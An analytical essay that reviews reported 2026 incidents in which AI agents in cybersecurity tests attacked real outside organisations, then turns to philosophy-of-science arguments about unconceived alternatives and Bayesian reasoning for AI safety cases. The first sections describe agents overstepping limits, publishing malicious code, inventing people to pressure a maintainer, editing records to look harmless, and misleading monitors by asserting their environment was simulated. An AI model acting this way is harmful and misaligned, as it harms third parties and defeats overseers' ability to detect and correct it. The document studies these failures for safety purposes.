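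The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public library that Python programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it realised that the system was real. Its stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on.

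AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

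The tests partly provoked this behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made it seem that the task could not be solved within the rules. But AISI also saw this behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

### What the threat models had listed

The general danger was well known. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had studied the risk of AI agents at four companies operating outside their developers' control. Anthropic's eight routes include a model copying itself to outside computers and a model running unnoticed inside the company.

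The summer's incidents do not fit these descriptions well. The agents were running where the testers had put them and working on their assigned tasks, and they harmed outsiders along the way. thezvi criticises Anthropic's threat model for focusing on intentional harm and neglecting harm that a model causes as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Anthropic could fairly answer that its eight routes concern catastrophes and that these few break-ins were not catastrophic. But according to thezvi, the events at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion included accidental corruption of the company's training process and safety research. Several of Anthropic's eight routes concern this kind of damage, which could still happen even if deliberate sabotage were ruled out.

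The behaviour behind the incidents was also already known. Anthropic identifies two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had described milder forms of both in earlier publications. One model had fixed prices in a business simulation after rationalising the decision, and another, Mythos Preview, had searched for users' passwords and other credentials. In April Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for previous models. The company now says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of these problems can be.

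So the main error was to underrate something people had already thought of. The testing also had a gap, since Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### How the incidents came to light

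AISI noticed its incident on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because general security monitoring had picked up unusual data leaving the system. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself.

Anthropic took much longer. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, which is investigating independently. The set included the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026.

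That date is a problem for the February report, which relied on people noticing warning signs and blunders, because an early Opus 4.6 had already blundered badly and nobody noticed for about seven months. The report's argument was mainly about whether a model could hide dangerous goals, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents, so a model can go unnoticed without being good at hiding.

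Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training tasks and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is a useful check, like mixing known harmful replies into the chatbot company's pile, but four is a small number. If a search has an independent probability *q* of catching each such incident, it finds all four with probability *q*⁴, so a search that catches only half would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, and the first pass could find only incidents that involved the internet.

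Anthropic also ran its monitors over the records to see whether they would have raised an alarm. One monitor, designed mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half the actions. But the monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. Written reasoning can therefore help or mislead a monitor, depending on how honestly the model reasons.

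On 30 July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By early September, it had withdrawn that explanation as too strong. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual pieces of the evidence were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

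### A new model that was worse than the last

Mythos 5's test results count against the continuity assumption. Anthropic tested its models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, and its successor Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. The test may be somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, since Anthropic chose scenarios that had produced biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models. But Mythos 5 also did worst in a re-creation of its own incident, taking severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

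Anthropic has not found a single cause, but it thinks one decision contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks that teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The second was trained without these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls dropping the tasks a mistake.

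The tests did detect a small change for the worse, as Anthropic had expected in February, but the company considered it tolerable. The tests did not indicate how badly the model would behave in the incident. Anthropic had said it would doubt its audit if, among other things, a model that had passed did something egregious and unexpected, and this incident comes close to that.

Some evidence also counts against the assumption of gradual progress. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the August report refers to a "capability jump" from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. After such a jump, the good behaviour of earlier models is weaker evidence of how the new model will behave.

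### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web quotes the report as giving the reason as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The report covers events up to 15 July, but Anthropic published it in mid-August, after the incidents had become public.

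Anthropic still thought its argument supported the old rating, but trusted the argument less. The incidents were evidence about how well Anthropic's tests and monitoring work, and the argument relies on both. If the tests and monitoring had missed one serious problem, there was more reason to think they had missed others. The Next Web's conclusion that the change reflects uncertainty and not new evidence therefore separates the two too sharply.

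thezvi agrees with the new rating and would have chosen it even if all the claims had seemed convincing, because the way Anthropic models the risk could itself be wrong. The correction is hard to judge, though, because a step from "very low" to "low" could stand for a doubling of the risk or a hundredfold increase. Anthropic also made it while its public explanation of the incidents was still the more innocent one from July.

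### Which assumptions survived

The claim that these models have no dangerous coherent goal held up fairly well over the summer. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. AISI's agents did not try to break into AISI's other systems. A model with a hidden goal of this kind would have had good opportunities to pursue it in both places.

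AISI's incident is less reassuring about deception. When someone publicly challenged the agent that had invented several people, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI says nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI does not report that the agents, which deceived outsiders, also tried to deceive AISI, but much the same skills would be useful for doing so. As of September, Anthropic had not yet assessed these transcripts, so its finding of no coordination or concealment covers only its own four incidents.

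The safeguards for public use also did well when Anthropic tried them on the old records. Its cyber misuse filters, which testers switch off for this kind of exercise, would have blocked all three incidents it has studied in depth. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen also caught the behaviour reliably, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic built them recently to catch attempts to leave the test environment.

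Evidence about training is also encouraging. When Anthropic continued training a half-finished Mythos 5 with more of the tasks that reward good conduct, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In the company's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, while a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This supports the warning from MacDiarmid's experiment and Anthropic's view that removing opportunities to cheat makes models safer. However, some of the models may have recognised the simulation, which makes the absence of attacks by the ordinary models less reassuring.

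Investigators could reconstruct most of these events because the models had written down much of their reasoning, even when it was biased. That evidence may not remain available, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to. It also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

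## Does the history of science show that experts miss serious alternatives?

Researchers had thought of most of the failures behind the AI incidents of 2026 but had underrated them. It is harder to find out how often experts miss a possibility altogether, because nobody can list the possibilities that everyone has missed. Historians can list some of the theories that past scientists missed, because later scientists thought of them. Philosophers use this record in a long debate about scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true, even about things too small, distant or ancient to observe directly.

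### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that scientists can compare only the theories that somebody has proposed, so their choice "may well be the best of a bad lot". To believe the best of these theories, they also need a reason to think that the true theory is probably among them, and comparing them does not provide that reason.

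Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let *L* be the claim that the lot contains the true theory. Then

*P*(the best theory is true) = *P*(*L*) × *P*(the best theory is true, given *L*)

Suppose the comparison is so one-sided that the last factor is 95%, but *P*(*L*) is only 40%. The winner then has a 38% chance of being true. Further evidence that widens the winner's lead without making *L* more likely cannot raise that chance above 40%.

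One reply is that evolution has given people a talent for finding the right theories. Van Fraassen answered that natural selection favours traits that helped in the past, which does not make a new theory likely to succeed in the future. Another reply is that scientists have to choose some theory to work with. He agreed, but pointed out that people can choose an option without believing it is a good one. A walker stranded in the mountains may try to jump a crevasse even if she thinks she will probably fall, because a night in the open would almost certainly kill her.

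The philosopher Peter Lipton thought van Fraassen's objection undermined itself, as Magnus (2009) explains in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*. Van Fraassen grants that scientists can reliably tell which of two theories is better. But Lipton argued that they can do this only if their background beliefs are roughly true, and those beliefs include theories they accepted earlier by the same kind of comparison. So anyone who trusts the comparisons has already conceded that scientists sometimes reach the truth.

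Lipton's argument shows that the method must have worked before, but not that it will work on the next question. A detective who knows a lot about fingerprints can rank five suspects well even if the murderer is a sixth person. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Finnur Dellsén likewise concludes that the most influential attempts to dismiss the objection as confused fail. He advises defenders of inference to the best explanation to revise the rule instead. Davey (2024) offers one revision in *There Are No Bad Lots*, under which scientists may use the rule only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry.

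### Stanford's argument from history

Van Fraassen needed only the possibility of a bad lot. Kyle Stanford tried to show that bad lots are common, first in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) and then at length in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists accept many theories by eliminating the alternatives, and this is reliable only if they have considered all the likely ones.
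2. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their time supported about as well as the theory they accepted.
3. Present scientists are probably in the same position.
4. So we should not believe present theories that rest on elimination, unless we have good reason to think that scientists have considered all the serious alternatives.

Stanford objects to using elimination to support what he calls fundamental theories, such as those about what matter is made of, the remote history of the Earth and the distant universe. In these areas, nobody knows how many possible explanations there are. He accepts elimination in everyday cases, such as when five people were in a locked house and we conclude that one is the murderer because the other four have alibis.

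He also excludes far-fetched alternatives, such as a demon that feeds us false experiences, since these cast equal doubt on every belief. He doesn't rely on rivals that no evidence could separate, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a well-known example. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Stanford thinks this case is harmless, because a sensible Newtonian can drop the claim about drift.

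The rival theories that worry him do make different predictions, but nobody has yet collected the evidence that would separate them. He argues that scientists keep getting into this position because each time they settle one question, they accept a theory that has another rival they haven't thought of.

### Darwin and the material of heredity

Stanford's best-known example is pangenesis, the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868. As Novick and Scholl describe it in *Presume It Not*, Darwin thought that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the reproductive material. In his theory, parents pass on dormant gemmules, which become active in the offspring and direct growth.

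The theory explained a great deal. It held that children resemble their parents because they grow from gemmules, particles that their parents' bodies shed. A parent could pass on a change acquired during life because the changed part of the body shed changed gemmules. An animal could regrow a lost limb because gemmules gathered at the wound, and a trait could skip several generations because gemmules could stay dormant.

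Darwin took for granted that the parent's body produces the material that produces the child's body. In modern genetics, parent and child resemble each other because both bodies develop from shared hereditary material. For example, a mother's freckles and her daughter's both result from genes that the mother inherited and passed on, so the mother's freckles do not cause the daughter's. Stanford argues that this kind of theory, called a common-cause theory, could explain the evidence of the time about as well as Darwin's theory of pangenesis, and that Darwin failed to conceive of it.

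Darwin publicly called pangenesis "provisional", but he wrote to his friend Joseph Hooker that if the theory was "now stillborn", he felt sure it would reappear one day under another name.

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton did think of a common-cause theory. He had tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits to see whether it carried hereditary particles, but the experiments failed to show that it did. He then proposed in *A Theory of Heredity* that a fertilised egg contains a large store of hereditary elements. A few of them develop into the cells of the body, while the rest stay latent and can pass to the next generation. According to Novick and Scholl, Darwin did not recognise this theory as a serious rival to pangenesis even when Galton presented it to him.

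The two theories may not have been equally well supported, though. The physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard had caused epilepsy in guinea pigs by operating on them, and claimed that their offspring inherited the tendency. The Darwin Correspondence Project notes that these experiments had convinced Darwin. Pangenesis explains such a result easily, but the result is much harder to explain if the body adds little or nothing to the hereditary material. So pangenesis had an advantage on the evidence as Darwin saw it, and his mistake was partly to trust a result that biologists no longer accept.

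Stanford finds the same pattern a little later in August Weismann. Weismann held that hereditary material passes between generations in a protected line of cells, which is much closer to the modern view. But he also thought that body cells become different because each receives a different share of the material. He missed the possibility that nearly every cell receives a full set and uses only part of it.

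### How this differs from the pessimistic induction

According to an older argument from history, the pessimistic induction, many past theories were successful but turned out to be false, so our successful theories will probably turn out to be false too. The philosopher Larry Laudan gave its best-known version in 1981. For example, nineteenth-century physicists had a very successful theory in which light was a wave in an invisible substance called the aether, but physicists now think no such substance exists.

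Stanford's argument concerns the people who think of theories, and Magnus argues that this makes the argument harder to answer. One of his two reasons is that a statistical argument needs a population to sample from. A definite number of physicists worked between 1800 and 1850, but nobody can say how many theories they considered, because it is unclear what counts as one theory or as considering it.

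The other reason concerns progress. A realist can answer Laudan by saying that today's theories are more precise and have passed harder tests than the ones that failed. But to answer Stanford in the same way, the realist would have to show that today's scientists are better at thinking of all the serious alternatives. Lipton compared science to natural selection, in which bad theories die out and good ones survive, but Magnus points out that selection can only pick from theories somebody has imagined.

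Magnus also thinks Stanford's argument explains Laudan's. On this view, past theories often turned out to be false because scientists had settled on the best theory they could think of. Kuhn's account of normal science gives a reason to expect this, since a field would get little done if everyone had to survey every possible framework first.

### How strong the historical evidence is

The second step of Stanford's argument has two weak points. One is whether the theories scientists missed were serious alternatives at the time. Stanford treats a theory as serious if some scientific community later accepts it. Magnus replies that whether a theory is serious depends on what people know at the time. In 1785, nobody could have measured the effects predicted by Einstein's special relativity, because everything physicists observed moved far too slowly. Relativity fitted all the evidence, but a physicist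 then would have had good reason to dismiss it as fantasy. Magnus compares it to the idea that we live in a computer simulation. We would accept that idea if we woke up outside the simulation, but that does not mean we should take it seriously now.

This objection rules out some of the most dramatic examples, but it is weaker against pangenesis. Galton proposed his alternative within about eight years of Darwin's publication, without needing a new kind of physics or a new instrument.

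The other weak point is that a scientific community may not share one scientist's beliefs. Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford that Darwin believed in pangenesis and missed the alternative, but they show that other biologists did not accept the theory. The critic George Henry Lewes praised it as a way of grouping facts, but objected that every part of it was an unproven inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted the things Darwin had merely assumed about gemmules, such as that they exist and can multiply.

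Novick and Scholl argue that these critics were applying an old scientific standard. Before using a cause to explain something, a scientist should have separate evidence that the cause exists and that it can produce that kind of effect. The critics could see that Darwin had not met this standard without thinking of the right alternative themselves. So Darwin's case supports Stanford's claim that individuals miss alternatives, but also shows how a community can limit the damage.

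Stanford's sample is also narrow, since his central examples all come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Samuel Ruhmkorff, who returns to the subject in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), has argued that the historical record is not evidence of missing alternatives in any particular area of science. That seems too strong, since repeated failure in one area is some reason to expect failures in others. But we cannot estimate from a few famous cases how often experts miss serious alternatives.

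### Are today's scientists any better at it?

Michael Devitt, a realist, accepts that scientists miss alternatives. He argues that this threatens realism only if the missing theories are radically different from the accepted ones, and that scientific methods have improved since the cases Stanford describes. Ludwig Fahrbach estimates that at least 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and says that the most successful theories have remained stable throughout that time. If the total amount of work doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of it dates from the last 60 years, which makes his estimate plausible. The failures that Laudan and Stanford cite come mostly from the earlier period, when far fewer people were testing theories or looking for new ones.

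Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that even if individual scientists are no more imaginative than Darwin was, a large community with good communication and the right incentives may find alternatives that no individual would. Stanford (2015) quotes his argument at length in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*.

Stanford replies that the biggest changes in how science works have made it more conservative. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most researchers were amateurs with independent means, who could pursue an odd idea without risking their income. Professional scientists depend on the good opinion of their colleagues. Since the Second World War, they have also had to persuade a panel of colleagues to fund a project before they can begin it. As projects grow larger, a senior scientist who pursues a strange theory also risks the careers of everyone in the laboratory.

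He supports this with several kinds of evidence:

- In a 1977 experiment, reviewers gave higher ratings to a paper's methods and presentation when its perspective agreed with their own.
- In a study from 2000, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above invented studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence in both was equally strong.
- The median age at which a researcher with a PhD first led a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002.
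- Researchers under 40 received more than half of that agency's competitive awards in 1980, but less than 17% in 2003.

The experiments on reviewers are the most relevant. A reviewer may reasonably think that an unorthodox treatment is less likely to work, but that is no reason to think worse of the methods used to study it. The figures on age are weaker evidence because they matter only if younger researchers are more likely to propose new theories. Kuhn believed this, but the figures don't show whether it is true.

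None of this evidence measures how many serious alternatives scientists miss. Stanford admits that it is hard to weigh these changes against the growth and increasing diversity of science, but concludes that scientists are more likely to miss alternatives than they used to be. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that we cannot assume the problem has gone away.

It also weakens Fahrbach's argument. We would expect theories to have remained stable since 1950 if they are true, but also, to some extent, if scientists have had little incentive to challenge them. Greater conservatism cannot fully explain this stability, because a false theory would also have had to pass a huge number of new tests. But stability is better evidence in fields where people have been free to look for alternatives and have had an incentive to do so.

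### Theories that are partly true

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists usually fail to think of some promising alternatives, and finds this unsurprising. He argues that it matters little, because a theory that is false as a whole can still have true parts. Augustin-Jean Fresnel believed in the aether, but his equations for how much light a surface reflects survived in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, which physicists came to accept without the aether.

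Stanford objects that realists can pick out the true parts only with hindsight. Fresnel could not have known that his equations would outlast the aether. Chakravartty answers that there is at least one way to tell in advance. We should trust claims about a property when we know enough about its causes and effects to manipulate it reliably. Physicists disagreed for decades about what electrons were, but they all believed in negative charge and could use it to produce effects in experiments. The theories of heredity that Stanford discusses do badly by this standard, since nobody could manipulate gemmules.

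This is a good defence of much of physics, but a weaker one of safety arguments. Fresnel's equations were still useful after physicists abandoned the aether, but a safety argument that is only partly true may be useless, because a single failure mode it leaves out can be enough to cause the harm.

### Observations, models and experiments nobody has thought of

Scientists also fail to think of things other than theories. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* (2019), Rowbottom applies the idea to observations, models, predictions, explanations, experiments, methods, instruments and the values scientists use to judge theories. Any of these can change how well the evidence seems to support a theory, even if nobody proposes a new theory.

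He illustrates an unconceived observation with an invented case in which rabbits died out long ago and nobody has heard of them. Archaeologists studying a lost civilisation find many pictures that they take to be of ducks, and conclude that the people worshipped ducks. Then someone digs up a rabbit, and it becomes clear that the pictures could just as well show rabbits. The archaeologists had recorded "pictures of ducks" as evidence without realising that this was already an interpretation.

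A theory can look worse than it is when scientists lack a model for applying it, because they can rarely get predictions from a theory alone. To predict how a real pendulum swings, for example, they need a model that leaves out details such as friction or the weight of the rod. For more than a century after Newton, nobody knew how much his theory could predict, because scientists lacked the models and mathematics to find out.

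A successful theory can make scientists' understanding seem more complete than it is. Newton's theory of gravity explained so much about the tides that eighteenth-century British scientists saw little point in studying them further. They assumed that only details, such as the shape of a coastline, remained to be filled in. They had missed other kinds of factors that mattered, such as Kelvin waves, which the Earth's rotation holds against a coast and which were not discovered until much later.

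Some useful experiments went untried for centuries although nothing prevented them. In a blind trial, participants do not know who is receiving the real treatment, so their expectations cannot explain the result. Blind trials need no special equipment, but the first recorded one took place only in the late eighteenth century, when a commission appointed by Louis XVI of France investigated a supposed healing force called animal magnetism. Until then, the apparent effect of any treatment being tested might have come from the patients' expectations.

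Rowbottom asks realists what reason they have to think that their confidence in a theory would survive if all the missing theories, models and experiments came to light. He does not infer that present scientists are missing things because past ones did, so he avoids the problem of Stanford's small sample. But he puts the burden of proof on the realist, and many philosophers reject that. Philip Kitcher answers worries about possible rival theories by saying that people should produce one, and then scientists can consider whether it is serious.

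Kitcher's answer is reasonable for a scientist deciding what to work on. But a developer writing a safety case already bears the burden of proof, so Rowbottom's question is fair, and it applies to tests as well as threats. A new method can change the evidence. As a small example, Anthropic found that a new software set-up more than doubled the speed-up its model achieved on one task.

### Which fields are most at risk?

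Magnus concludes that Stanford's argument works only case by case. It applies where scientists relied on elimination without good reason to think they had considered all the serious alternatives. He doubts that anyone could calculate an average for science as a whole, because scientists' reasons for relying on elimination differ so much between fields. Still, the debate suggests that four features of a field matter.

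First, a field's age matters because many people in an old field have had time to propose rival theories and see them fail. Davey's revised rule usually permits inference to the best explanation only late in an inquiry, and Ruhmkorff thinks evidence that no alternatives are missing may build up in the long run. But even an old field can miss an alternative, since Newton's mechanics was more than 200 years old when Einstein published special relativity. Research on how modern AI models acquire goals is only a few years old, so it does not yet have a long record of failed rivals.

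Direct tests of a proposed cause are better evidence for it than its ability to explain the facts. Biologists became much more confident about heredity when they stopped inventing particles to fit the facts. They used breeding experiments to show that some inherited factor made a difference, then traced these differences to chromosomes, and later showed that nucleic acids carried inherited traits. At each step, they had evidence for the cause beyond how well it explained what they saw. AI researchers can sometimes do something similar. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests in the training data but kept the same insecure code, the model's other answers stayed normal. This result is better evidence about the cause than a good explanation alone. But nobody can run such experiments on a model that does not exist yet.

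Diversity helps if people with different assumptions join a field and can act on those assumptions. The gentleman amateurs Stanford describes were a socially exclusive group, but each could pursue his own theory. A much larger profession may contain fewer independent lines of thought if everyone answers to the same reviewers. Better communication can make this worse. In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's simplified models of scientific communities, researchers who share more information agree sooner but are also more likely to settle on a wrong answer.

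The last feature is how far a field extrapolates beyond what people have tested. Special relativity shows how misleading a good record can be. The theory differs from Newton's by a factor of

1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *v* is an object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, about 30 kilometres per second, this factor differs from 1 by about one part in 200 million. At half the speed of light, it differs by about 15%. Every observation made in 1785 fitted Newton's theory, and adding thousands more at similar speeds would have revealed nothing about what happens at much higher ones.

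Extrapolation can also be safe. Astronomers have seen the Sun's gravity bend starlight, and Magnus thinks they can reasonably conclude that other stars do the same, because the Sun is a typical star. Physicists in 1785 had no comparable reason to think that very fast objects behave like slow ones. Anyone arguing that a much more capable AI model will behave like its predecessors needs a reason to think it resembles them in the relevant ways, beyond the fact that many of them behaved well.

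## Is failing to find an alternative evidence that there is none?

A developer who has searched hard for missing threats and found none will naturally feel somewhat reassured. Stanford's argument from the history of science is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't quantify that doubt, and a decision about a particular model requires some idea of how much reassurance the search justifies. In probability theory, failing to find a threat is evidence that there is none if the search had some chance of finding one that existed. The strength of the evidence depends on that chance, which people rarely measure.

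### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the company in the chatbot example considers two hypotheses, *H*₁ (the chatbot is harmless) and *H*₂ (it gives visibly harmful replies to one message in 100). If *E* is the clean run of 10,000 tests, and the bar means "given", then

*P*(*H*₁ | *E*) = *P*(*H*₁)*P*(*E* | *H*₁) ÷ [*P*(*H*₁)*P*(*E* | *H*₁) + *P*(*H*₂)*P*(*E* | *H*₂) + *P*(*C*)*P*(*E* | *C*)]

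The sum on the right has to cover every possibility, so it needs a third entry, *C*, the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed possibilities is true.

*P*(*E* | *C*), the probability of the clean run if something unlisted is wrong, has no definite value, because the catch-all includes both failures that would have shown up at once and failures that no test could catch, in unknown proportions. Under *H*₂, by comparison, the probability of the clean run is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

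Suppose the company starts with a probability of 0.6 that the chatbot is harmless, 0.3 that it is visibly harmful and 0.1 for the catch-all of failures it hasn't listed. The tests almost rule out visible harm. The probability that the chatbot is harmless then rises to nearly 1 if testing would have revealed every unlisted failure, but only to 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86, if it would have revealed none of them. The 10,000 results don't favour either assumption.

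The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists avoid the problem by comparing only the listed hypotheses with each other. The catch-all drops out of the ratio between *H*₁ and *H*₂, so the ratio stays enormous whatever anyone thinks about unlisted failures. This is a sensible way to choose between two theories, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to release a chatbot, because that decision depends on the probability of harm from any cause.

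Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, kept the catch-all in *Scientific Inference* (1970) and treated it as a reserve of probability. A serious new hypothesis gets its probability from the reserve, and the older hypotheses keep theirs. But the reserve may be too small. A company that set aside 0.1 cannot give a new explanation a probability of 0.2 without lowering the probabilities of its existing explanations.

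Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn develop this idea in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), calling it open-minded Bayesianism. They give the catch-all a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In one version, the unknown quantities remain explicit in every calculation, so the chatbot company would have to report a range such as 0.86 to 1. In another, every probability is conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true, and the company would report nearly 1 with that condition attached. This second figure can mislead readers who forget the condition.

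When somebody thinks of a new theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, keeping the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. People can then ask how well the new theory fits evidence they already had. This is awkward in ordinary Bayesian reasoning because known evidence has a probability of 1 and so cannot raise the probability of any theory.

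### When the list grows

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that keeping the old ratios is often wrong. They study "awareness growth", which happens when people come to consider a possibility that had never crossed their minds. In one of their examples, you see your partner entering your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had never considered, that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. This suggestion should make you think an affair is less likely compared with the two simply being good friends, although you had already considered both of those possibilities.

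The experiments on hidden traits in lists of numbers are a similar case. Suppose a developer trained a model on carefully filtered text from a misaligned one. The developer always knew the new model could be harmless or misaligned, but thought it much more likely to be harmless because of the filter. On learning that traits can pass through text that looks innocent, the developer should shift probability from "harmless" to "misaligned". Taking a little probability from a reserve for unconsidered possibilities, while keeping the old ratio between these two, would miss most of what the discovery meant.

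People can only estimate how likely a surprise is until it happens, and then they need to revisit earlier judgments that relied on not having thought of it. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that people learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to become aware of new possibilities. A field that was surprised several times last year has reason to reserve a large share of probability this year for alternatives it has not thought of, provided it is still working on the same sort of problem.

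### The no-alternatives argument

Some physicists defend string theory, which nobody can yet test directly, partly on the ground that decades of work have produced no good alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger ask whether this could ever be evidence for a theory. They use four variables:

- *T*: the theory agrees with all the relevant observations, including future ones.
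- *F*: scientists have not found an alternative.
- *Y*: the number of alternatives that really exist, meaning theories that meet the same requirements and fit the same data, whether or not anyone has thought of them.
- *D*: how difficult it is for scientists to find one.

They then make five assumptions. First, *F* bears on *T* only through *Y*, so if we knew how many alternatives existed, we would learn nothing more about the theory from the failure to find one. Second, the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. Third, scientists are no more likely to fail to find an alternative when there are more of them, and no less likely to fail when the problem is harder. Fourth, more alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right. Fifth, we are unsure about *Y*, and for at least two numbers we consider possible, the lower one makes both *T* and *F* more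 probable.

From these assumptions it follows that *P*(*T* | *F*) is greater than *P*(*T*). Write *t* for the probability of *T*, and *f* for the probability of *F*, at each value of *Y*. A few lines of algebra give

*P*(*T* | *F*) − *P*(*T*) = Cov(*t*, *f*) ÷ *P*(*F*)

where the covariance measures how far *t* and *f* rise and fall together across the values of *Y* that we consider possible. Both fall as *Y* grows, so the covariance cannot be negative, and the fifth assumption makes it positive.

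The theorem establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. The covariance depends on what we already believed about the number of alternatives. Someone certain that there are exactly 1,000 gets a covariance of zero and learns nothing from the search, while someone who thinks there are either none or very many may learn a lot. Critics can therefore object that the argument's conclusion mostly reflects the opinion about *Y* that went into it. Stanford's cases are evidence for expecting more alternatives than scientists usually do.

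Researchers may also fail to find an alternative simply because the problem is hard. Dawid has suggested elsewhere that they can check this against their field's record, by asking whether earlier theories without known rivals went on to pass their tests. Particle physics has a record of that kind, but threat modelling for advanced AI has hardly had time to build one.

The second assumption is doubtful for AI as well. A more capable model may have more ways of causing harm, and each may be harder to foresee. The missed threats would then be concentrated where the search is worst, and a success rate averaged over easy and hard cases would overstate how well the search works.

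### How much a failed search is worth

For a list of threats, the argument takes a simpler form. Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that the list leaves out no serious pathway, meaning no serious way in which harm could come about. Let *m* be the chance that the search would overlook a missing one. If nothing is missing, the search will certainly find nothing (ignoring false alarms), so

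*P*(list complete | nothing found) = *q* ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*]

Suppose that *q* is 0.5 and the search would overlook a missing pathway 30% of the time. Finding nothing then raises the probability that the list is complete to 0.5 ÷ 0.65, or 0.77. Now suppose that the searchers share a blind spot and would overlook a missing pathway 90% of the time. Finding nothing then raises the probability only to 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 0.53.

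| Prior that nothing is missing | Search overlooks 30% | Search overlooks 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The two teams could work the same hours, produce the same list and honestly report that they had found nothing else. Neither team could tell from how thorough it felt it had been which column it was in.

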